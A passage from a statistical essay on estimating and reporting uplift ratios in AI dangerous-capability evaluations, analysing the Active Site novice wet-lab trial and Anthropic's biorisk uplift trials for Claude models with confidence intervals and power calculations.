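*The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (Nath, Saha and Wang, 2022) builds a similar correction into the effective sample size, which would reduce 36 to about 32. It then uses that sample size to calculate several intervals for a ratio, including the log and score intervals.

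In Nath and colleagues' simulations, with 20 to 50 clusters per group, every method had median coverage between 94.3% and 95.5%. This is encouraging, but the within-cluster correlations were only 0.1 to 0.25, lower than those of most AI agents. Nath and colleagues also kept only the simulated datasets for which all 17 intervals existed, which removed some of the hardest cases.

One of their real examples shows how much clustering can matter. In 16 trials of low-dose antidepressants, 60% of patients on the drug had side effects, compared with 39% on placebo. A log interval for the ratio of these rates is about 1.37 to 1.74 if it ignores clustering by trial, while their adjusted score interval is 1.10 to 2.22.

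### Are the tasks a sample or the whole target?

The design effect applies if the tasks represent a larger set of tasks that the evaluator cares about. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls the success rate over that larger set *generalized accuracy* and the success rate on the tasks in the test *benchmark accuracy*.

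If the evaluator wants to know accuracy on the benchmark itself, the choice of tasks isn't a source of error, so only the second term of the variance remains, which equals the binomial variance times 1 − ρ. In the example of 120 successes against 80, the 200 runs per side then give as much precision as 400 independent runs, compared with 36 when the choice of tasks is a source of error. The interval for the ratio narrows to between 1.30 and 1.73.

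NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the publication, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also recommends mixed models, which jointly estimate the variance between questions and within them. These can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions.

Most claims about dangerous capabilities extend beyond the tasks tested. A developer who says that a model triples someone's chance of success at cyberattacks is talking about more than the 20 attacks in the test, so those tasks are a sample. The sample is rarely random, because evaluators choose tasks they can build and grade, and no standard error accounts for that selection.

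If a claim is only about the tasks tested, those tasks are the whole population of interest. The AI Security Institute's simulated network attack is a single task, so its 6 completions in 10 runs against 3 in 10 can support a ratio for that network but not for networks in general. We can't estimate how much the ratio varies between tasks from one task, however many runs there are.

### Model and baseline on the same questions

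If the model and the baseline answer the same questions, a set that happens to be easy raises both scores, and much of the error cancels in the ratio. Let c be the correlation between the two observed rates over repeated samples. The earlier formulas then become

relative bias ≈ CVy² − c × CVx × CVy

relative variance ≈ CVx² + CVy² − 2c × CVx × CVy.

Suppose CVx is 0.1 for the model and CVy is 0.2 for the baseline. If the rates are independent, the relative standard error is √0.05 = 0.224 and the relative bias is 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, the relative standard error falls to √0.03 = 0.173 and the bias to 3%. Even a perfect correlation would leave a relative standard error of 0.1 and a bias of 2%, because the model's relative error is only half the baseline's and can't fully offset it. If the model and baseline tend to succeed on different questions, the correlation is negative, which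 raises both the bias and the variance.

When each side answers every question once, the relative variance has a very simple form:

(questions on which exactly one of them succeeds)/(model successes × baseline successes).

Take the earlier example of 30 successes in 50 against 20 in 50, and suppose that these are the same 50 questions:

| | Baseline succeeds | Baseline fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model succeeds | 18 | 12 |
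| Model fails | 2 | 18 |

The correlation is 0.5. The two disagree on 14 questions, so the relative variance is 14/(30 × 20) = 0.023 and the standard error of the ratio is 0.23, compared with 0.31 for independent groups. The log interval narrows from 0.997–2.26 to 1.11–2.02, which excludes 1. Koopman's score interval, in the form given earlier, assumes independent groups, so it can't use the pairing.

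Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance and gives a paired standard error for the difference between two models, but his worked example understates the benefit. In it, two models have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The variance per question is 1/6 without pairing. By his formula, pairing subtracts 2 × 1/24, which leaves 1/12, but he gives 1/9. Because of this mistake, he estimates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, when under his assumptions it takes 727.

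Pairing and repeated runs often occur together. If both models in the earlier example (120 successes in 200 runs against 80 in 200) attempt the same 20 tasks, and their success rates on those tasks have a correlation of 0.6, the interval becomes 1.07 to 2.10. This is narrower than the 0.93 to 2.42 for two separate sets of tasks, but wider than the 1.22 to 1.84 for independent runs.

Pairing offsets more of the design effect when the models differ by about the same amount on every task. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, had 2,400 answers, which were worth only 407 independent ones for comparisons between groups of prompts. But all the models answered the same prompts, so the paper argues that applying a design effect to comparisons between models would correct in the wrong direction. That holds if a hard prompt is about equally hard for every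 model.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) studied AI code editing with 36 tasks and 13 repeats of each. The original sample-size calculation treated the pairs as independent, which was a poor assumption. Even with pairing, the differences had design effects of 2.4 to 12.4, because the effect of the feedback varied from task to task.

A single calculation handles both problems. For each task, the remainder is the model's successes minus R times the baseline's successes, where R is the estimated ratio. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared remainders, divided by the baseline's total number of successes. In the 50-question example, this gives √21/20 = 0.23, the same as before. With repeated runs, each task still contributes one remainder, so neither ρ nor c has to be estimated separately.

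### Several models against one control group

Control participants are expensive, so a study may compare several models with a single control group, as Anthropic did in its trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. If the control group does unusually badly, every model's uplift ratio is too high.

Let XA and XB be the observed rates for groups with models A and B, and Y the rate for the control group. The log ratios are log XA − log Y and log XB − log Y. If the three groups are independent, the only part the log ratios share is log Y, so their covariance is its variance, which is about CVy². The correlation is therefore

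CVy²/√[(CVa² + CVy²)(CVb² + CVy²)],

where CVa and CVb belong to the two assisted groups. With a control CV of 0.2 and model CVs of 0.1, this is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8.

Other fields have used this covariance for years. Lajeunesse (2011) derived it for ecological experiments in *On the meta‐analysis of response ratios*. *A global meta-analysis of yield stability in organic and conservation agriculture* applies it to crop yields. *How to Conduct a Bayesian Network Meta-Analysis* likewise sets the covariance between two comparisons in the same trial equal to the variance of the baseline group.

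For success rates, the covariance between two log ratios that share a control group is (1 − p0)/(n0p0), as in *Gleser & Olkin (2009)*, a worked example for the metafor statistics package. In one of its studies, 150 of 2,000 control participants had the outcome, and the treatment groups had 1,000 people each. The correlation between the first two log ratios is only 0.27, because the control group is large and adds little noise. Uplift studies usually have few successes in the control group, so it adds more noise.

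The shared error cancels when we compare the models with each other:

(XA/Y)/(XB/Y) = XA/XB.

Suppose the uplift ratios are 3 for model A and 2 for model B, with the same CVs as before. Their separate log intervals overlap, at 1.94 to 4.65 and 1.29 to 3.10. But A's rate is 1.5 times B's, and the log of that ratio has a variance of only 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, which gives an interval of 1.14 to 1.98. Treating the two uplift ratios as independent would give a variance of 0.10 and an interval of 0.81 to 2.79, which includes 1 and so would not show a difference between the models. The bias falls from 4% to 1% because the denominator is now model B's rate, which is more precise.

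Averaging ratios that share a control group doesn't reduce the control group's error. With a control group CV of 0.2 and ten models that each have a CV of 0.1, the average log ratio has a standard error of √(0.04 + 0.001) = 0.20. An analyst who treated the ten ratios as independent would report 0.07.

### Shared people and questions in a real study

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study of novices, which reported a main odds ratio of 4.16, combined several kinds of sharing. It used eight benchmarks and two groups of participants. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, typically one task each, under one condition.

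The ten people in the first group shared 206 questions, most of them answered by two people each, so each person gave about 40 answers or more. A person's answers aren't independent of each other, because some people are better at the work than others. Alternating the conditions cancels much of this difference in skill, because each person contributes to both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. It doesn't cancel differences in how much people benefit from a model. If the log of the benefit has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people, the standard error with ten participants is at least 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.16, however many questions they answer. Alternating could also let participants use what they learned from a model on a later question without one, which would shrink the measured uplift.

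The 95% interval for the odds ratio was 2.63 to 6.87, but Zhang and colleagues don't say which statistical model produced it. They analyzed participants' written comments with mixed models that allow for differences between people and between questions. Those models would suit the accuracy data too, but the paper describes them only for the comments. The interval doesn't appear to be a plain log interval, which would divide and multiply the estimate by the same factor. Here the lower end is the estimate divided by 1.58, and the upper end is the estimate multiplied by 1.65. The interval may have come from simulation. Without knowing the model, a reader can't tell whether the interval accounts for having only ten people in the first group.

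If baseline accuracy was exactly 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to success-rate ratios of 2.4 and 5.3. But the reported accuracies of about 5% and 17% are adjusted figures and can't be simple averages, because assisted novices scored at least 0.25 on six of the eight benchmarks. Even if they had scored zero on the other two, their average would have been 27%.

The adjusted figures are probably a mixed model's estimates for a typical person and question, which can be far below the average success rate. For example, if half the questions have a success rate of 1% and half have 50%, the average is 25.5%, but the rate at the average log-odds is 9%. The ratio of typical rates can therefore differ from the ratio of average rates, which is the uplift ratio used here.

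The ratios for single benchmarks are easier to interpret but are based on very few baseline successes. The ratio of 5.4 given earlier comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which had 60 questions. If one person answered each question under each condition, the control score of 0.051 represents about 3 correct answers, and a log interval for the ratio would be roughly 1.7 to 17, even if every answer is treated as independent. If two people answered each question under each condition, the score represents about 6 correct answers, and the interval would be roughly 2.4 to 12. Both counts are far below the 33 expected successes that the variance formula needs at a baseline rate of 5%.

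Pooling the benchmarks gives more successes, but it also combines different effects. The ratio was 4.0 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and 0.92 on Long-Form Virology, where all participants received a paper that described the method they needed. The written benchmarks also used the same ten participants, so errors caused by who took part don't average out across them.

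## How do the formulas perform on a pass/fail laboratory trial?

In 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a trial that tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Each participant belonged to one group and either passed or failed each outcome, so no one's results count twice in a ratio and the simplest version of the formulas applies. The formulas work well for one of the three outcomes below, which had 42 successes in the control group. The other two had 9 and 5 control successes, and for these the variance formula and the plain delta interval are unreliable, but the log interval stays fairly close to the published score interval.

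### The trial and its test

Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. After everyone took a four-hour course on using language models, Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The assisted group had current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) turned off.

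The trial had five tasks, and the assessors didn't know which group a sample came from. The primary outcome, which the team registered before participants started, was success at all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 4 of 77 assisted participants (5.2%) and 5 of 76 controls (6.6%) achieved it. The ratio of these rates is 0.79.

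The team originally registered a one-sided z-test, which treats the difference between two success rates as normally distributed. There were too few successes for that approximation, so the team switched to Fisher's exact test in its final analysis plan, before it learned who was in which group. Fisher's test treats the total number of successes as fixed. Nine people achieved the primary outcome, and if the models made no difference, the chance that at least four of the nine would be in the assisted group is 0.759, which is the published p-value.

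Switching from the z-test to Fisher's test made no practical difference for the primary outcome, where the z-test gives a p-value of 0.64, but it mattered for cell culture. There, Fisher's test gives 0.059, just above the 0.05 cutoff, while the z-test would have given 0.042. Cell culture had plenty of successes, so the reason for abandoning the z-test didn't really apply, and Fisher's test tends to give p-values that are too large. Still, a team that picks its test before unblinding can't pick the one that favours its hypothesis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a cutoff of 0.005 for novel causal claims and puts more weight on estimates with intervals, so either p-value is weak evidence by its standard.

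### Three outcomes compared

For participants as randomised, the paper gives counts only for the primary outcome, but we can reconstruct the other counts. Its success rates for cell culture, 68.8% and 55.3%, must be 53 of 77 and 42 of 76. For virus production, it gives a ratio of 1.535 and a difference of 6.3 percentage points, and Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives rounded rates of 18% and 12%. Only 14 of 77 and 9 of 76 fit all of these figures.

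| Outcome | Assisted | Control | Ratio | Plain delta | Log | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53/77 | 42/76 | 1.25 | 0.93 to 1.56 | 0.97 to 1.60 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Virus production | 14/77 | 9/76 | 1.54 | 0.35 to 2.73 | 0.71 to 3.33 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| All three core tasks | 4/77 | 5/76 | 0.79 | −0.22 to 1.80 | 0.22 to 2.83 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

(The paper sometimes calls its score interval "exact", but the method doesn't guarantee 95% coverage.)

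For the primary outcome, the plain interval would mislead a reader, because its upper limit of 1.80 appears to rule out a doubling of the success rate, while the score interval allows ratios up to 2.62. A true ratio of 2.62 could come from success rates of 8.4% in the assisted group and 3.2% in the control group, which would produce on average about 6.4 and 2.4 successes. The observed counts of 4 and 5 are not unlikely enough under those rates to exclude them.

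The log interval does much better. For virus production, both of its limits are within about 2% of the published ones, even though the control group had only 9 successes. For the primary outcome, its upper limit is 8% higher than the score interval's, which is a cautious error for anyone trying to rule out a large uplift.

Fieller's interval for the primary outcome is 0.04 to 5.56, more than twice as wide as the score interval. The five successes in the control group are just enough to keep Fieller's interval finite.

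We can also check the mean and variance formulas against exact values, which we compute by treating the observed rates as the true ones and summing the binomial probabilities. The exact values again exclude repeats with no successes in the control group.

| Outcome | Mean, formula | Mean, exact | Standard deviation, formula | Standard deviation, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
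| Virus production | 1.69 | 1.73 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| All three core tasks | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.89 |

This roughly matches the earlier thresholds. At a baseline rate of 55%, the variance formula needs about 22 expected successes, and cell culture had 42. For the other two outcomes, the formula needs more than 30, and they had 9 and 5.

The primary outcome also shows how large the bias can get. If the true rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, the models would reduce the success rate by about a fifth, but the estimated ratios would average 1.00 over many such trials, so someone who averaged them would conclude that the models had no effect. The second-order mean, 0.94, accounts for about two-thirds of this bias.

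Even with 40 control successes, the choice of interval can decide whether a result looks significant. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 in the assisted group passed cell culture, compared with 40 of 64 in the control group, a ratio of 1.28. The plain interval starts at 0.99, while the log and score intervals both start at 1.02. The score interval is the better guide to sampling error, but this comparison excludes people based on their attendance after random assignment, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

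### What the pooled estimate says

After seeing the data, the team also fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks, because so few people had completed the core tasks. In this model, a participant's chance of passing a task depends on the task, the participant's general skill and whether the participant had access to language models. The effect of access can differ between tasks, but the Bayesian model *partially pools* these effects, pulling each task's estimate towards the average across tasks.

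The model estimates that language models multiply the success rate on a "typical" task by 1.42. The 95% *credible interval*, which contains the ratio with 95% probability if the model and its prior are right, is 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any improvement is 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, even though the observed ratio was 0.79. That observed ratio is based on only four successes against five, so the other results largely determine the estimate.

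Partial pooling assumes that the tasks are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the data we have no reason to expect a larger effect on one task than on another. Novartis (2025), in a guide to using data from earlier clinical trials, makes the equivalent assumption that each trial's parameter, including a new trial's, is drawn from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. If τ is close to zero, all the trials share nearly the same value and the analysis pools them almost completely. If τ is very large, the results of one trial give us almost no information about another. In Active Site's model, tasks take the place of trials, and the estimate of 1.42 is a prediction for a new task from the same distribution.

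I'd want more than five tasks for that prediction.

Five tasks give only a rough idea of how much the effect varies, so the prior has considerable influence. The tasks also may not be exchangeable. Judging by the participants' chat logs, the models seem to have given usable instructions for cell culture but often wrong ones for molecular cloning. The observed ratios, 1.25 for cell culture and 0.85 for molecular cloning, are consistent with this.

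The team compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Allowing for differences in participants' skill improved the predictive score by about 54 points. Pooling the effects across tasks improved it by only about 2 points, which is little evidence for choosing between pooling and treating each task separately.

The pooled interval and the score interval for the primary outcome happen to share an upper limit of 2.62. The score interval's limit is for success at all three core tasks. It uses only the nine successes on that outcome and assumes nothing about how the tasks relate. The pooled limit is for a single typical task and depends on the prior and an assumption of exchangeability.

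An upper limit on the uplift for one task doesn't apply to a sequence of tasks. If success on each task were independent, a ratio of 1.42 on each of three tasks would give a ratio of 2.9 for the sequence, which is above 2.62. Anyone who wants to rule out a large uplift for the whole sequence should therefore cite the primary outcome's interval, or the model's estimate for the core tasks if they accept the model's assumptions.

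The tasks are far from independent. To explain why the result for the full sequence differs from the results for single tasks, Active Site describes the chance of passing all three core tasks as the product of the three separate chances. In the control group that product is 55% × 18% × 12%, or about 1.2%, which would be one person in 76. Five people passed all three, presumably because the same people tended to do well on everything and because participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production. The ratios don't multiply either, since the product of the three observed ratios is 1.6, about twice the observed ratio for the full sequence.

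All of these limits describe mid-2025 models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that those models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial could find a larger uplift.

### How the trial lost its power

*Power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. The team planned for success rates of 18.8% in the control group and 40.4% in the assisted group, a ratio of 2.1. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power with the one-sided z-test. But the control group's actual rate was 6.6%, so it had 5 successes instead of the expected 14 or so.

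At the observed control rate, the paper's power estimates are about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 (a success-rate ratio of about 1.9) and 73% for an odds ratio of 3 (a success-rate ratio of about 2.7). These estimates look optimistic, because summing binomial probabilities for Fisher's test, which the trial used, gives roughly 24% and 58%. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, so its non-significant result is poor evidence that the models had no effect.

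The variance formula would have been unreliable even if the trial had gone as planned, because 14 expected successes in the control group is about half the number required at a baseline rate of 19%. Detecting a big difference can take a smaller sample than estimating a ratio well.

Forecasters also expected more successes. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known. Their median predictions were 12% for the control group and 27% for the assisted group. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. The survey came too late to influence the trial's size, because Active Site approached the forecasting team in August 2025, when the trial was already under way.

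The trial is much stronger evidence against the median prediction for assisted novices than against the one for unassisted novices. The 95% Wilson interval for the assisted group's true success rate is 2.0% to 12.6%, far below the predicted 27%. The interval for the unassisted control group is 2.8% to 14.5%, which includes the predicted 12%.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that the trial is also valuable because it established a baseline for novices, which experts had disagreed about. He suggests that this would help people interpret a later trial that found, say, an uplift of 15 percentage points. The trial does narrow the range of plausible baselines, but not enough to convert that uplift into a precise ratio. The ratio would be 6.3 if the true baseline is 2.8%, and 2.0 if it is 14.5%.

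## What range of values fits the 2.53-fold uplift reported for Claude Opus 4?

Active Site's participants passed or failed each task. Other uplift trials grade each person's work on a scale and divide one group's mean score by another's. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and reported a ratio of 2.53. It gave each mean score with a "±", and the range of true ratios that fits the result depends on what the "±" means. The range is about 1.8 to 3.9 on one plausible reading and about 1.6 to 5.4 on the other. Both ranges contain 2.8, the highest ratio that Anthropic considered acceptable.

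### The trial and its undefined error

In the attack-planning trial mentioned earlier, Anthropic gave its groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write their plans. The control group had only the internet. The other groups also had Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, with safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

| Group | Mean score | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|
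| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The rounded scores for Opus 4 give a ratio of 2.52, which is the figure used in the calculations below.

The trial has no successes to count, so the score interval doesn't apply. The delta method and Fieller's method still work, but they need the standard error of each mean. Anthropic doesn't define the "±" in its description of the trial. It could be that standard error, the standard deviation of individual scores, or the half-width of a 95% confidence interval.

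Another result in the same document hints at what "±" means. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% ± 0.30% of harmful requests. At that rate, individual responses scored as harmless or harmful have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so this "±" can't be a standard deviation. It would be a standard error if there were about 1,700 independent responses, or the half-width of a 95% confidence interval if there were about 6,600. Anthropic used tens of thousands of prompts, which fits the half-width better, although prompts repeated in several languages aren't independent. But a different team ran those tests, so "±" may mean something else in the planning trial.

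### Three readings of ±13%

The next table shows 95% intervals for the ratio under each reading. The first reading requires a group size, so we use 9, the middle of Anthropic's range.

| Meaning of ± | Standard error of each mean | Plain delta | Log | Fieller | Second-order bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4.3 points | 1.60 to 3.44 | 1.75 to 3.63 | 1.82 to 3.88 | 0.08 |
| 95% half-width | 6.6 points | 1.11 to 3.93 | 1.44 to 4.41 | 1.56 to 5.35 | 0.18 |
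| Standard error | 13 points | −0.24 to 5.28 | 0.84 to 7.54 | 1.05 upwards, no upper limit | 0.68 |

In the first row, dividing 13 points by √9 gives a standard error of 4.3 points for both means. As a fraction of the mean, that is 0.069 for the assisted group and 0.173 for the control group. The first-order variance formula then gives the ratio a standard error of 2.52 × √(0.069² + 0.173²) = 0.47. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.92, so the plain interval is 1.60 to 3.44. The bias is 2.52 × 0.173² = 0.08, so if the observed means were the true ones, repeated trials would give an average ratio of about 2.60.

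The third reading is unlikely. With nine people per group, a standard error of 13 points implies that individual scores have a standard deviation of 39 points. If scores run from 0 to 100% and average 25%, the standard deviation can't exceed about 46 points, and it gets near that only if almost everyone scores 0 or 100%. A detailed rubric that gives partial credit is unlikely to produce such scores. The first reading implies a standard deviation of 13 points and the half-width reading implies 20, both of which are unremarkable.

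The three methods disagree more as the control group's mean gets noisier. Its coefficient of variation is 0.17, 0.27 or 0.52 on the three readings, all above the limit of about 0.15 suggested earlier for the variance formula. The next terms of the expansion raise the standard error by only about 10% on the first reading, but by at least 23% on the second. Fieller's interval is the right choice here because it tests each candidate ratio without approximating the quotient.

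Even Fieller's interval is a little too narrow on the first reading, because 1.96 is the right multiplier only when the standard deviation is known. With nine people in each group and similar spreads, a t distribution with 16 degrees of freedom is more appropriate, and its 97.5% quantile is 2.12. Using 2.12 widens the plain interval to 1.52–3.52 and Fieller's to 1.77–4.05. The exact group sizes matter about as much. Fieller's upper limit would be 4.24 with 8 people per group and 3.92 with 10.

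On the second reading, the upper limit of 5.35 also depends on the choice of quantile. If Anthropic calculated its half-widths from a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, the standard errors are smaller than in the table, and using 16 degrees of freedom for the ratio lowers the upper limit to 4.92. Whether a ratio of 5 fits the data therefore depends on details that nobody outside Anthropic can check.

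### Is the true ratio above 2.8?

The observed 2.53 is below both of Anthropic's thresholds, 2.8 for acceptable risk and 5 for significant additional risk.

But 2.8 lies inside every interval in the table. If the true ratio were exactly 2.8, a trial like this would produce a ratio of 2.52 or less about 29% of the time on the first reading and 36% on the second. The ratio would have reached the 2.8 threshold if one of the nine control participants had scored 22.5 points lower, which would have made the control mean 22.5%.

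A ratio of 5 is much harder to reconcile with the data. It falls outside all three intervals on the first reading. On the second, it lies inside Fieller's interval but outside the other two, which are less reliable when the control group is this noisy.

The trial shows that Claude Opus 4 improved the plans, since the 95% interval for the difference between the two mean scores excludes zero on all three readings. The difference is 38 points, with an interval of 26 to 50 points on the first reading, 20 to 56 on the second and 2 to 74 on the third. But the trial was too small to show whether the improvement was below 2.8-fold.

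Anthropic reached a similar conclusion without giving an interval. It wrote that the result was "sufficiently close" that it couldn't rule out the need for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it was considering. That was the right way to treat an estimate just below a threshold, because a developer that only compared 2.53 with 2.8 would have declared the risk acceptable.

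The decision also drew on evidence beyond this trial. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model over several days and reported substantially increased risk in some areas. On two long automated tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72. Anthropic treated scores above 0.80 as evidence for the higher level and scores below 0.50 as evidence against it. Some other results were evidence against the higher level. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 knowledge questions, well short of the threshold of 27, and every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical error.

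The same trial also contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower standard. If "±" means a standard deviation, Sonnet 4's Fieller interval is 1.19 to 2.61, which supports a ratio below 2.8, though only narrowly with a t quantile. If "±" means a 95% half-width, the interval is 1.00 to 3.61, and the trial can't rule out a ratio above 2.8 for Sonnet 4 either. Anthropic had other reasons for its decision, including scores of 0.55 and 0.635 on the two automated tasks. It also acknowledged that the trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4.

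The evidence that Opus 4 was more helpful than Sonnet 4 is stronger, because the shared control group cancels when we compare them. Opus 4's mean score was 1.5 times Sonnet 4's, with a log interval of 1.21 to 1.87 on the first reading and 1.07 to 2.09 on the second.

### Can a score be five times 25%?

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI noticed that the upper threshold, five times the control group's 25%, is 125%. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), they asked whether an assisted group would really have to score that much to show significant additional risk. They posed this as a question because Anthropic hadn't stated the range of possible scores. The threshold might make sense if scores could exceed 100%.

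Scores written as percentages probably stop at 100%. If so, no ratio in this trial could have exceeded 4, and a perfect model's ratio would have fallen between the two thresholds. We could then learn nothing about the model from a result below 5.

The objection applies to the observed ratio. The true ratio could still be 5, because the true control mean may be well below 25%. On the half-width reading, the best-fitting true means with a ratio of 5 are about 65% for the treatment group and 13% for the control group, which are both possible scores. Fieller's upper limit of 5.35 similarly corresponds to about 65% and 12%. The upper end of the interval is this high because the control mean is uncertain.

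The upper threshold has an alternative form, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If raw uplift means the plain difference in scores, Opus 4's 0.38 is far below the threshold, and 0.8 lies outside the interval for the difference on all three readings. Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may have divided the difference by the assisted group's score, though they find that definition less natural. The arithmetic supports their guess, because the formula then equals 1 − 1/R, which is exactly 0.8 when R is 5, so the two forms of the threshold would agree for every control score. Opus 4's raw uplift would then be 0.60. A control score of 25% would still put the threshold out of reach, because the largest possible value would be 0.75.

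Even below the ceiling, the ratio falls when the control group improves and the model adds as many points as before. If both groups had scored 10 points higher, the difference would still be 38 points, but the ratio would drop from 2.52 to 2.09. Once the control group scores above 36%, a ratio of 2.8 is impossible because scores can't exceed 100%. Easier tasks, more time and better-qualified participants all raise the control score, so a threshold chosen for one trial can't be applied to another without adjustment.

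Ho and Berg also point out that Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the reasoning behind the thresholds. They still think the company was largely justified in adopting the stricter safeguards, because the available evidence couldn't rule out the risk.

### How Anthropic reported later trials

Anthropic used a ratio as a threshold again in November 2025, then moved to other measures. The table covers its system cards up to September 2026 and leaves out Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

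| Model and date | Human-run test | Criterion for concern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Written protocol | Ratio above 2, or under 4.5 critical failures out of 18 | Ratio 1.97; 5.8 failures |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Written protocol | Under 1.8 critical failures | 6.6 failures |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Creative planning | Significant difference from controls, with some full successes | Ratio about 2; no full success |
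| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Written protocol | Under 1.8 critical failures | 4.3 failures |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Chemistry planning | Experts' judgement | "Significant uplift", no ratio |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Expert ratings from 0 to 4 | Experts' judgement | Median of 2 among biologists |

The Opus 4.5 trial shows most clearly why a ratio needs an error estimate. Anthropic had registered a twofold threshold in advance. The assisted group's mean score was 0.668 and the ratio was 1.97, which implies a control mean of about 0.339. Twice that is about 0.678, so the assisted group missed the threshold by about one percentage point. The text gives no standard error or interval for the ratio.

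We can roughly estimate the uncertainty by using the spread from the earlier trial. A later system card lists 10 assisted participants and 11 controls. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points in both groups, Fieller's interval would be 1.55 to 2.61, and a larger standard deviation would widen it. A result of 1.97 is therefore no evidence that the true ratio is below 2. Anthropic considered critical failures as well as the ratio, and it acknowledged that ruling out the next capability threshold was less clear than it would have liked.

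The same trial shows the effect of a stronger control group. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, while those in the corresponding Opus 4 trial had two. The assisted groups' mean score rose 34%, from 0.498 to 0.668, but the ratio rose only 8%, from 1.82 to 1.97, because the implied control mean also rose, from about 0.27 to 0.34. Anthropic sensibly compared each assisted group with its own controls, but with a control mean of 0.34, even a perfect mean score in the assisted group would give a ratio of only about 2.9.

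In February 2026, Anthropic gave the Opus 4.5 group's mean score as 0.61 instead of 0.668, and its account of the trial doesn't explain the change. With the same control mean, the ratio would be 1.80. This change is about as large as many of the differences between models that these trials are supposed to detect.

The creative-planning trial for Opus 4.6 involved 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology. Anthropic had said in advance that it would look for a significant difference between the assisted and control groups. It reported that the assisted participants scored roughly twice as high, again without giving an interval. The only significance result it gave in the text was for Opus 4.6 against Opus 4.5, where it found no significant difference.

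For the written protocol, Anthropic dropped the ratio and judged the assisted group only by its average number of critical failures (mistakes that would each make the whole procedure fail). This removes the noisy denominator and makes the threshold easy to interpret. But the criterion no longer measures uplift, because it doesn't depend on what people can do without the model.

At the same time, Anthropic consulted experts and lowered the threshold from 4.5 failures to 1.8, which made it harder for a model to trigger concern. Anthropic reported that the 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, which would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Even the best protocol had two failures, so there is little statistical doubt that the group's average was above 1.8. Anthropic also reported that the assisted group did significantly better than the six controls,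 but it gave no ratio or p-value in the text.

In the chemistry trial for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. A ratio would be of little use with so few controls. If the three had averaged 25% with a standard deviation of 13 points, their mean would have a coefficient of variation of 0.30, twice the limit for the variance formula. Anthropic wrote that the model provided "significant uplift" over the control group, but did not say whether "significant" meant statistically significant or just large.

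For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported experts' ratings of how much the model helped, but no uplift ratio. Two of the three chemistry experts gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. Anthropic published 95% bootstrap intervals for some of the automated tests, which are easy to repeat. It also said it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

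## How should a study be sized and reported if its ratio will be held against a threshold?

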